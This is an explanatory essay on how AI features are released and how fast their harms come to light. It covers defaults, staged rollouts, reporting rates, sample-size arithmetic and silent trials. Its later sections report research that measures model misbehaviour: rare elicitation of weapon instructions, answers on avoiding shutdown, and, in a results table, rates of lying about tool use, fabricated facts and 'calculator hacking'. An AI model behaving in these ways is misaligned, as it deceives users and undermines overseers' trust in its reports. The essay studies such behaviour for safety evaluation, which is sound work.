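# Default-on launches and opt-in rollouts: how the way an AI feature is distributed affects how early its harms are found

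## How AI features reach people, and why it matters for finding harm

Software companies now add artificial intelligence (AI) features to products that people already use. Search engines show summaries above their results, email programs help with writing, and social media apps offer image tools. A company can release a new feature to everyone at once, to the people who ask for it, or to a small share of users picked at random. It can also run the feature for a while without showing users the results. Some features do harm that their makers did not foresee. For instance, a summary may reverse the meaning of a doctor's letter, or an image tool may put a real person in an invented scene. The way a company releases a feature affects how soon it learns of such harm and how many people have been harmed by then.

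### The ways to release a feature

An email app might add a tool that writes a one-line summary of each incoming message. After an update, a summary appears above every message. The feature is **default-on** because it is active for people who have done nothing to choose it. If users can turn the summaries off in settings, it is also **opt-out**.

The maker could instead show a button that offers summaries and change nothing for people who ignore it. The feature is then **opt-in**, meaning a person gets it only after asking for or agreeing to it. Many companies begin with an opt-in beta, a pre-release version for volunteers, usually with a warning that it may go wrong.

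In a **staged rollout**, the maker first releases the summaries to one account in a hundred. It watches the complaints and error logs for a week, widens the release to one account in ten, and keeps widening it if nothing goes wrong. If something does, the maker can return those users to the earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. The first stage is often also an A/B test, a randomised comparison in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

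A **holdout group** is the reverse of a first stage. One in fifty accounts, chosen at random, goes without the summaries for a year while everyone else gets them. The maker can compare the two groups on things that change slowly, such as how often people miss appointments mentioned in their messages.

In a **shadow test**, the tool summarizes real messages, live or recorded, but the app doesn't show users the summaries. Engineers compare the summaries with the messages. Wrong summaries can't mislead users, but engineers also can't see how users would react to them.

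Companies combine these options. A default-on feature can be released in stages, and the people in the first stage may never learn that they were in it. An opt-in product can reach millions of people, as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has. People have to choose to use ChatGPT before it affects them as users, but after that, changes to it, including new versions of the model behind it, mostly arrive by default.

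However an AI feature is distributed, three quantities matter when it turns out to be faulty. The first is the time to notice, from launch to the first sufficient evidence of the harm. The second is the number of people exposed by then. The third is the time to undo, or response delay, from that evidence until exposure stops. People continue to encounter the fault during this delay.

Suppose the email summaries reach 10 million people on the first day. Staff have good evidence of a fault on the third day and need two more days to withdraw the feature, so all 10 million people are exposed to the fault for five days. If the first stage had covered one account in a hundred, only 100,000 people would have been exposed. But a hundredth of the users also produce a hundredth of the complaints, so staff might need much longer than three days to notice the fault. How much longer depends on how rare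 the fault is and how many of the people it hurts report it.

### How strongly a default fixes exposure

Of these three quantities, the default most directly affects how many people are exposed, because many people leave a default alone. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with a total of 73,675 participants, each comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where people chose between two options, the increase was about 27 percentage points. If 30 people in 100 accept something when asked, an increase of that size means about 57 have it when it is on by default.

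The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance, and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. A feature that arrives in a familiar app through an official update seems to fit both descriptions.

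Any such average calls for some caution. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open, and psychologists have argued for several years over how well nudges work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reviews the dispute. A 2022 synthesis of 447 results put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. Two teams then corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and got averages of about zero. Replication Index objects that the corrected models still imply large differences between nudges, so neither 0.43 nor zero describes any particular one. On defaults specifically, Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of unpublished studies and found that the missing ones, if anything, had larger effects, though they advise caution about that check because the results vary so much. The 27 points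 are good evidence that defaults often move many people, but a poor forecast for any single AI feature.

Figures for AI features themselves are scarce, and the best public ones concern the browser Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, faced a user backlash when its incoming chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, talked of bringing AI into the browser. Mozilla then sped up work on a set of switches called AI Controls. Help Net Security's *Firefox to let users manage and block AI features* gave the release date as 24 February 2026 and listed the features covered, including page translation, tab grouping and link previews. A master switch blocks all of them. Mozilla promised that this switch would also stop reminders about future AI features and that users' choices would survive updates.

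In the months after the launch, about 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features, according to Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*. Users were more likely to turn off features closer to generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*, from The Next Web, reports that Firefox has around 200 million monthly users. That would make 2 million people who turned AI off completely, 6 million who turned off specific features, and more than 190 million who left everything as Mozilla had set it. The true counts of people who turned something off are probably lower, since the controls came to the desktop browser.

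These numbers do not measure approval or how many people knew that the switch existed, and 1% of everyone might be a large share of those who had heard of it. Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. The Next Web suggests that the people who demanded a switch did not follow through, or found that they liked the translation tool.

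It is also unclear what "on" means in Firefox. In a thread on Mozilla's support forum, *AI features seem to be opt-out instead of opt-in*, a longtime user complained that an update had turned AI features on. Another participant replied that the default setting, "Available", leaves a feature idle until the person uses it. If so, the 190 million people who changed nothing were offered AI features but did not necessarily use them. Mozilla has not said how many of them ever saw AI output, which is the number that matters for finding harm.

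Companies can lose money when a default-on practice becomes opt-in. In April 2021 Apple stopped automatic tracking of iPhone users and required apps to ask permission first. An article in the Deccan Herald reports an estimate that Snap, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube together lost about $10 billion that year as a result. This case concerns advertising, but a company that expects to earn money from people using an AI feature also has a financial reason, unrelated to finding faults, to turn it on by default.

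### The case for wide early release

Companies also defend releasing AI systems on safety grounds. OpenAI has made this argument at most length, using the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and applying those lessons to the next one. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because testers cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. OpenAI had given developers and researchers access to its language models since June 2020, and it later credited that use with insights about misuse that it could not have gained otherwise.

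A few thousand testers will almost certainly miss a fault that turns up once in a million uses. Google made a similar point in 2024 about the AI summaries in its search engine, whose oddest mistakes came to light once millions of people were using them.

It also matters who the testers are. People who volunteer for a beta tend to be curious about the technology and ready for errors, while people who take the first line of a search result at face value are unlikely to sign up. Statisticians call this selection bias, and research on defaults suggests roughly how large it could be. If 30 people in 100 would opt in to a feature and 57 would keep it when it comes switched on, then a trial of volunteers would have missed nearly half of its eventual users.

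OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* ties the company's position to how it expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, to arrive. If AGI arrives in a sudden leap, earlier systems offer little practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. If it arrives through a series of steadily more useful systems, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI now holds the second view and attributes its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early text generator, to the first.

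Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on that release, disputes this history. As Fortune (2025) reported, Brundage pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which amounts to iterative deployment. This means that a developer can learn from real use and still start small. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI described releasing systems "to a steadily broadening group of people", and in the later one it anticipated limiting some future systems to trusted users. Taken at its word, OpenAI's case supports eventually reaching a large and ordinary public, but not switching a feature on for everybody on the first day.

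### The case for asking first

Opponents object to using the public as a test group at all. A columnist in The Hill imagines a drug company that admits to safety problems and proposes to solve them by "gradual iterative deployment" among its customers. The columnist argues that nobody would accept this, because drug makers must show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it, and may not experiment on people outside a controlled trial. The comparison is fair on consent, since people in a drug trial know they are in one. It is weaker on detecting harm, because drug trials also move from small groups to larger ones, and regulators keep collecting reports after approval because some side effects are too rare for any trial to catch.

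The argument about consent reached a wider audience in July 2026, when Meta launched its AI model Muse Image. A tool built on the model could put any adult with a public Instagram account into a generated picture unless they had opted out. Meta shut the tool down after three days, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026). Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported the objections. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said that nobody should wake up to find their face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". The talent agency CAA called for "clear, documented consent" before any third party uses a person's likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. Meta responded that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual and defamatory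 images of real people.

By late July the question had widened to automatically enabled AI features in general, which WBUR discussed on the radio in *Opt in or opt out?* (2026). Vargas (2026), in *You can stop using AI*, reported a UK survey in which most people thought avoiding AI had become difficult or impossible, though some deliberately limited their use. Not every critic wants all AI features to be opt-in. In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, insists on people's right to opt out of having their data train AI, but treats the removal of unwanted AI features as nice to have.

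CAA's demand would stand even if Meta had shown that a default-on launch exposed every defect within an hour, because the agency could still say that its clients never agreed to take part. But Muse Image also raises a problem for the argument that wide launches find harms sooner. Axios reported that Meta did not notify people when someone made an image of them, so a person harmed this way may never learn of the harm or be able to report it. A wide launch speeds up detection only if the people it harms can notice the harm and have someone to report it to.

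The other reason for asking first is that a small group of willing users limits the damage. If the email summaries go wrong among 5,000 volunteers, at most 5,000 people get a bad summary, and each of them knew the tool was new. But if each volunteer reads 20 summaries a day, the group reads only 100,000 daily. A fault that affects one summary in a million would turn up about once every ten days, and whoever received it might not notice.

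## How many people must use a feature before a harm shows

The 5,000 volunteers might read summaries for weeks without encountering the one-in-a-million fault, or one of them might hit it on the first morning. The expected wait depends on the harm rate (the share of uses that cause a given harm) and on how often the group uses the feature.

### The chance of seeing a harm at least once

Write h for the harm rate and n for the number of uses so far. A single use escapes the harm with probability 1 − h. If one use has no bearing on the next, all n uses escape it with probability (1 − h)^n. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is therefore

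1 − (1 − h)^n

After ten days and a million summaries, the chance that the volunteers have seen at least one bad summary is only 63%. It reaches 95% after 30 days and 3 million summaries. If 10 million people had the feature by default and each read as many summaries as a volunteer does, they would pass 3 million in about 22 minutes.

Companies usually do not know h, the probability of harm per use. They have run a trial of n uses without a harm and want to know how high h could still be. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced at least one harm more than 95% of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − h)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − h) is very close to −h for small h, h is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After a million uses without a harm, the rate could still be about 3 in a million.

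The rule is a standard tool in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature and notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group within a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. It also raises two questions about any report of zero harms: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they follow for how long?

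Testing for rare and serious harms can take an impractical amount of use. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, examined how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the report found that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Failures of AI features can also be very rare. In 2024 Google said its AI search summaries broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million queries. At one in 7 million, a tester would need 21 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing a violation.

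*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to safety testing by red teams, groups who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. For any feasible number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For harms that rare, the paper recommends demanding another kind of evidence instead of larger tests. Some researchers try to forecast rare failures from small samples, while OpenAI, as described above, seeks to learn from real use.

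The rule of three also covers only harms somebody has thought to look for. Suppose the summary tool has a thousand different faults, each occurring once in a million uses. Together they spoil one summary in a thousand. A test of 100,000 summaries would find about 95 of the faults, and after engineers fixed them, the tool would still spoil about 90% as many summaries as before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to decide when to stop testing in such cases. Testers keep updating an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of failure, and they stop once it falls below a threshold chosen beforehand. They cannot fix the length of the test in advance, because failures might be spread over so many rare kinds that almost all of them remain unseen.

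### How much harm is done before a feature stops

After a harm is first seen, somebody has to report it, staff have to believe the reports, and the company has to act to stop it. The reporting rate, r, is the share of harms that reach someone able to act on them, and k is the number of reports staff need before they accept that something is wrong. E is the number of uses per day, and D is the response delay in days.

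Each harm leads to a report with probability r, so k reports take k/r harms on average. The feature then runs for another D days, during which E uses a day at harm rate h add h × E × D more. The expected total is

k/r + h × E × D

The launch size E appears only in the second term, the harm done during the response delay, which is proportional to E. The first term doesn't depend on launch size. If one victim in 20 complains and staff need five complaints to notice the problem, about 100 people have to be harmed first, however long that takes.

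If a fault harms one use in 50,000, users report 5% of harms, and the developer needs five reports to detect the fault, detection takes about 100 harms, or 5 million uses. In this example, the developer responds three days after detection.

| Uses per day | Time to five reports | Harms by then | Harms during the delay | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 days | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| 1 million | 5 days | 100 | 60 | 160 |
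| 10 million | 12 hours | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| 100 million | 1.2 hours | 100 | 6,000 | 6,100 |

At 100 million uses a day, the company learns of the fault 100 times sooner than at 1 million, but the fault does 38 times as much harm. The two terms are equal at about 1.7 million uses a day. Below a certain size, shrinking the launch further prevents little harm. Cutting it from 1 million uses a day to 100,000 prevents 54 harms but means the company learns of the fault 45 days later. If the feature is good for most people, they go without it in the meantime.

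These are averages, and five reports are few enough that chance can noticeably change when they arrive. At 1 million uses a day, the fifth report arrives after five days on average, but a wait of anywhere from under two days to about ten would not be unusual.

An absence of reports is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because companies see only the harms that people report. If r is the share of harms that get reported, no reports in n uses rules out only harm rates above 3/(r × n). With a 5% reporting rate, a million uses without a report are compatible with 60 harms. The fault in the example, which causes 20 harms per million uses, has a 37% chance of producing no reports in a million uses. If the company took the lack of reports as reassurance and expanded the launch to 10 million uses, the next stage could cause up to 600 harms at a rate still consistent with what the company had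 observed.

Some methods for staged rollouts therefore start from the damage a company is willing to accept. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) gives the example of a company that doesn't want to lose trips from more than 1,000 users. In *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023), the company sets a budget for total damage and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. Before each stage, an algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left and picks the largest group that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget acceptable. The estimate comes from comparing users with and without the feature, so it covers only damage that shows up in something the company already measures.

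### Publicity and the response delay

The table uses the same three-day delay for every launch, which is unrealistic. A fault that appears on 100 million screens gets into the news, and executives who would leave a complaint from a small trial in a queue may act the same afternoon. This is a real advantage of a wide launch, but a launch 100 times larger needs a response 100 times faster to cause no more harm during the delay. A company with 100 million uses a day would have to withdraw the feature within 43 minutes to match the harm that a launch at 1 million uses a day causes in three days. The smaller launch could leave the fault in place for 300 days before the harm during its delay reached 6,000. Even with the outcry over Muse Image, Meta took three days to shut the tool down.

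The size of a launch may also change how many people complain. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists media attention and a drug's newness among the things that affect how many side effects get reported. If a quiet trial lowered the reporting rate from 5% to 1%, detection would take 500 harms instead of 100. At 1 million uses a day, detection would take 25 days and the total would be 560 harms, still far below 6,100. But volunteers may just as well report more than the public, since the company has usually asked them to.

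The 1.2 hours in the table depends on another assumption that favours wide launches, which is that people complain the moment something goes wrong. If everyone took a day to complain, the company would get its fifth report a day later, and by then there would be 20 more harms at 1 million uses a day and 2,000 more at 100 million. Real delays vary a great deal. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn largely from the media. Incidents with self-driving cars took 170 days on average to appear there, while the median delay since 2021 for deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) was one day.

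They also found that some harms have no response delay in the usual sense, because nobody can stop them. Deepfake software had been copied thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and no company or regulator can recall it. By contrast, Uber suspended its autonomous operations immediately after one of its self-driving cars killed a person in 2018. A company can also withdraw an AI feature that runs on its own servers, although this does not delete images people have already saved.

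### How many harms anyone reports

The 5% reporting rate in the example is a guess, but estimates from medicine and consumer protection give it some support. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of drug reactions are reported. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) found from surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission that 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies.

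About 45% of these victims complained to someone other than family and friends, and 30% complained to the seller or manufacturer. The maker of an AI feature is in the seller's position, so 5% may be too low a reporting rate for a harm that people recognise. But some harms are harder to recognise than others. Around 20% of people cheated in debt-relief schemes complained to an agency or bureau, compared with fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product, perhaps because dieters who don't lose weight are slower to blame the product. Similarly, someone who misses an appointment because of a bad email summary may blame their own memory.

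Reporting rates can be much lower. In each of four law enforcement cases, Raval found several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than actual victims. If only one harm in 1,000 is reported to the company, detection in the worked example takes 5,000 harms. At 1 million uses a day, the fault runs for 250 days before the company detects it, and at 100 million, for two and a half days. Total harms are 5,060 and 11,000, so the wide launch does only about twice as much harm, rather than 38 times as much. The case for wide release is strongest for harms that people hardly ever report, provided that enough of them eventually do.

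Whether people report grave harms more reliably than minor ones depends on the setting. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

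Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee about surveys conducted while Bejar was a consultant at Instagram. In any week, 51% of users said they had had a bad experience, 1% of those reported the content, and 2% of the people who reported it got it removed. Per million users, that is 510,000 people with a bad experience, 5,100 who reported the content and about 100 who got it removed. The reports were also hard to act on, since Bejar's earlier work at Facebook had shown that well over 90% of reported problems broke no company rule.

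Bejar's earlier team raised the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed Facebook's form for reporting bullying from 11% to 82%. The team rewrote the form in teenagers' own language and asked what had happened and how it felt. The new form was longer and covered more problems. These figures measure how many people finished the form, not how many decided to report, so they do not convert directly into r. But even a fourfold rise in the reporting rate, from 5% to 20%, would reduce the number of harms needed to detect the fault in the example from 100 to 25, at any launch size.

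Most AI products collect feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes how people used these buttons in scenarios that researchers gave them to act out. Participants readily used the thumbs for unhelpful answers. When the problem seemed more serious, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they saw the buttons as a simple vote. Adding a flag beside the thumbs confused some participants. A product may therefore receive few reports of dangerous answers even if it receives many about unhelpful ones.

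Another approach is to look for complaints where people already make them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and the model selected 575,000 as describing harms from AI or worries about it. In a check of 100 posts, the model found 97% of the relevant ones, though 30% of those it selected were irrelevant. The model then sorted the selected posts into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones.

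One of the narrower categories was grief over the loss of an AI companion, with about 8,500 posts. These posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew an older model that many users were attached to, and again when it retired that model in February 2026. The effect was visible within days. Unlike a company's own logs and feedback buttons, the method can also pick up harms to people who do not use the product, such as those whose faces appear in other people's generated images.

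The result is less encouraging for finding a rare fault in a single feature. The researchers built their categories from all 18 months of posts, so they found the jumps in hindsight. To keep the material manageable, they gave the model only the 20,000 most common of 43,000 themes, so five complaints about wrong medical summaries would probably have been left out. Harms are easiest to find when they upset many people at once, as the withdrawal of a popular model does. Rowe and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and that no search can find a harm until someone talks about it.

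News reports are a worse guide. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state recorded at least one collision every month. The database had no incidents in more than half of those months, and the two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12).

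Complaint counts also mean little without the number of uses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots in the US encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It starts from OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and assumes that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which people sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. Someone counting only the harmful conversations would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per user.

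After removing duplicates and composite stories from a large news-based collection, Mengesha and colleagues found three individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025. Comparing that count with the 4 million conversations shows how little of what happens in private conversations reaches the news. It does not give a reporting rate, because most of those conversations presumably did not end in injury.

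### Harms that raise an existing rate

Five complaints are enough to reveal a harm only if they can be traced to the feature. Many harms also happen without the feature, which only makes them slightly more common. Suppose one person in 1,000 forgets to pay a bill in a given month, and email summaries raise this to 1.1 in 1,000 because they sometimes leave out the due date. Few of the people who forget will suspect the summaries. The company can find the effect only by comparing a group with the feature to a group without it.

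The usual rule for the size of each group is n = 16 × variance / difference². Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) show in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* that the 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which here is 0.001 × 0.999, and the difference is 0.0001. The company therefore needs about 1.6 million people in each group, and would still miss the effect one time in five.

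In a group of about 1.6 million people, about 1,600 would have forgotten a bill anyway, and the feature adds 160. Halving the increase to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.105% would take more than 6 million people per group, while detecting a doubling to 0.20% would take about 24,000. A staged rollout to a few thousand people can catch a feature that doubles a common problem, but not one that raises it by a tenth. If 100 million people had the feature, a rise from 0.10% to 0.11% would mean 10,000 extra missed bills a month.

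These figures assume that every observation is independent, which is rarely true when one person uses a feature many times. Someone whose bank writes confusing emails, for example, may get a bad summary every week. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the standard formula gives 1,440 sessions per group, while a formula that allows for repeat visits gives 3,986. In one of their real tests, the correction extended the planned length from one week to four. Outcomes concentrated among a few people are even harder to test. *Beyond Normality* (2025) calculates that for some very uneven online measures, such as the number of virtual gifts a streamer receives, a reliable test can need hundreds of millions of users. Money lost through bad AI advice might follow a similar pattern, with most people losing nothing and a few losing a great deal.

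### People missing from the early group

The calculations so far apply the same risk to every user. Suppose a company tests a feature on 100,000 people, and the feature harms only teenagers, at a rate of one in 5,000. If teenagers make up 15% of the public, a random sample would include about 15,000 of them, so the company should expect three harms and has a 95% chance of at least one. If the testers are volunteers and only 1,000 (1%) are teenagers, the expected number of harms is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 18%.

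Underreporting makes the harm even harder to detect. If 5% of cases are reported, the company has about a 14% chance of hearing of at least one with the random sample and about a 1% chance with the volunteers. The company would need 1.5 million volunteers to include as many teenagers as the random sample.

If no harm appears in the trial, the company might apply the rule of three to all 100,000 testers and conclude that the harm rate is at most 3 in 100,000. The true rate for teenagers is almost seven times that. Applying the rule to only the 1,000 teenagers who took part gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000. Real volunteers may differ from the public in several ways at once, and a company can correct only for the differences it has recorded.

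The same distortion affects the harms people report. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) surveyed people who had been harmed and others who knew them, and collected 185 accounts. Only 13 concerned someone under 18, yet according to Mengesha and colleagues most high-profile suicide cases involving chatbots concern teenagers. Either the survey or the high-profile cases could be unrepresentative. Nobody can work out teenagers' risk from either source without knowing how many teenagers use the chatbots and how many of those harmed come forward.

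### Harms that no small early group reveals

Some harms take too long to appear in an early group, however well the company chooses its members. A person may take months to become dependent on a chatbot, or to lose a skill that a writing tool has taken over. The grief that Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit arose only after people had grown attached to a model and then lost it. Adding people does not help, because following 10 million users for a week does not reveal what happens to them in the sixth month. Companies have to wait, and meanwhile they need a comparison group without the feature.

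Other harms appear only when many people use a feature at once. If a navigation app sends one driver in 100 down a quiet street, the residents hardly notice, but if it sends every driver, the street jams. A randomised comparison can miss this even at a fairly large scale, because drivers without the feature sit in the same jam and the two groups look alike. Li and colleagues' release method assumes that one user's result does not depend on who else has the feature. That is reasonable for a tool that corrects spelling but doubtful for one that fills a website with generated posts, which people read whether or not they use the tool.

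The formula uses a fixed h, but misuse often follows publicity, so for deliberate abuse h depends on who has heard of the feature. Some Reddit users in Rowe and colleagues' collection said that people had made sexual images of them after a widely used AI tool began letting users remove clothing from photos. A closed trial attracts people who are curious about a product, while news coverage also attracts people who have a victim in mind. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use an image tool to humiliate someone. A group of 5,000 volunteers would have about a 5% chance of including at least one such person. A launch to 10 million people would include about 100, who could teach the method to others.

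## Testing on recorded traffic before anyone sees the output

All of these harms require someone to receive the feature's output, and in a shadow test no user receives it. The maker of the email summary tool could run it on a million of last week's messages and have people or another model check the summaries.

The rule of three applies to recorded messages as it does to live ones, so the test still needs many uses to find a rare fault. But detection now depends on the share of bad summaries that the checkers recognise, rather than the share that victims report. The checkers probably recognise well over 5% of summaries with a fault as plain as a wrong date.

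### A silent trial on kidney scans

Engineers can also run a new system on live inputs to see whether it handles current data. In medicine this is called a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's own trial in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage, to predict which children would eventually need surgery.

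The model scored 0.90 in its first test, on a random fifth of a collection of 1,643 kidneys. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.50. From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on 523 kidneys from new patients without showing its predictions to the doctors treating them. The score fell to 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

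The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original collection and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it scored 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

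The first test had missed the fault because its images came from the same collection as the training images and shared their format. If doctors had relied on the model, they could have sent healthy infants for tests that involve a radioactive tracer and a urinary catheter. This fault affected every prediction, so a few hundred kidneys were more than enough to reveal it.

### Forecasting failures that never occurred in the test

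A shadow test of a million uses will probably miss a fault that occurs once in ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such faults by measuring how likely each query is to cause one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Asking each query once would probably show only refusals, but measuring these probabilities shows which queries are most likely to get a harmful answer.

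The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers and counting the harmful ones. They then used the ten highest probabilities from a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among tens of thousands of queries.

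The prediction relies on a regular pattern. If the highest failure probability in a sample of queries is written as 10^(−x), then x shrinks by about the same proportion each time the sample grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^(−4) and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−3). Then x has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the pattern holds, x will be 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 0.6%, and about 1.7 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about 2%. So although no query in the test of 1,000 had more than a 0.1% chance of failing, the worst of 100,000 would be expected to fail about one time in 50.

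The score −log(−log p) of the worst query in n rises in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

When 900 queries were used to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous instructions came within a factor of ten of the true value. By the rule of three, 900 queries without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 300. Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most extreme ones. Forecasts that are too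 low matter most here because they could persuade a company to release a model it should have held back.

The method also worked on more ordinary use. The researchers tested a model under 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, using multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

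In all of these experiments, a model wrote the queries, and the small and large samples came from the same source. The results are therefore evidence that the method can handle an increase in scale, but not that it can handle a change in what people ask. The largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, while widely used models answer billions of queries a day.

### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers wrote about tests built from ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) described a fuller version of the method. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are forms of disallowed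 content, such as hate, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as lying about having used a tool. After the release, the same checker examines replies that users received, so the researchers can compare their predictions with what happened.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

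| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

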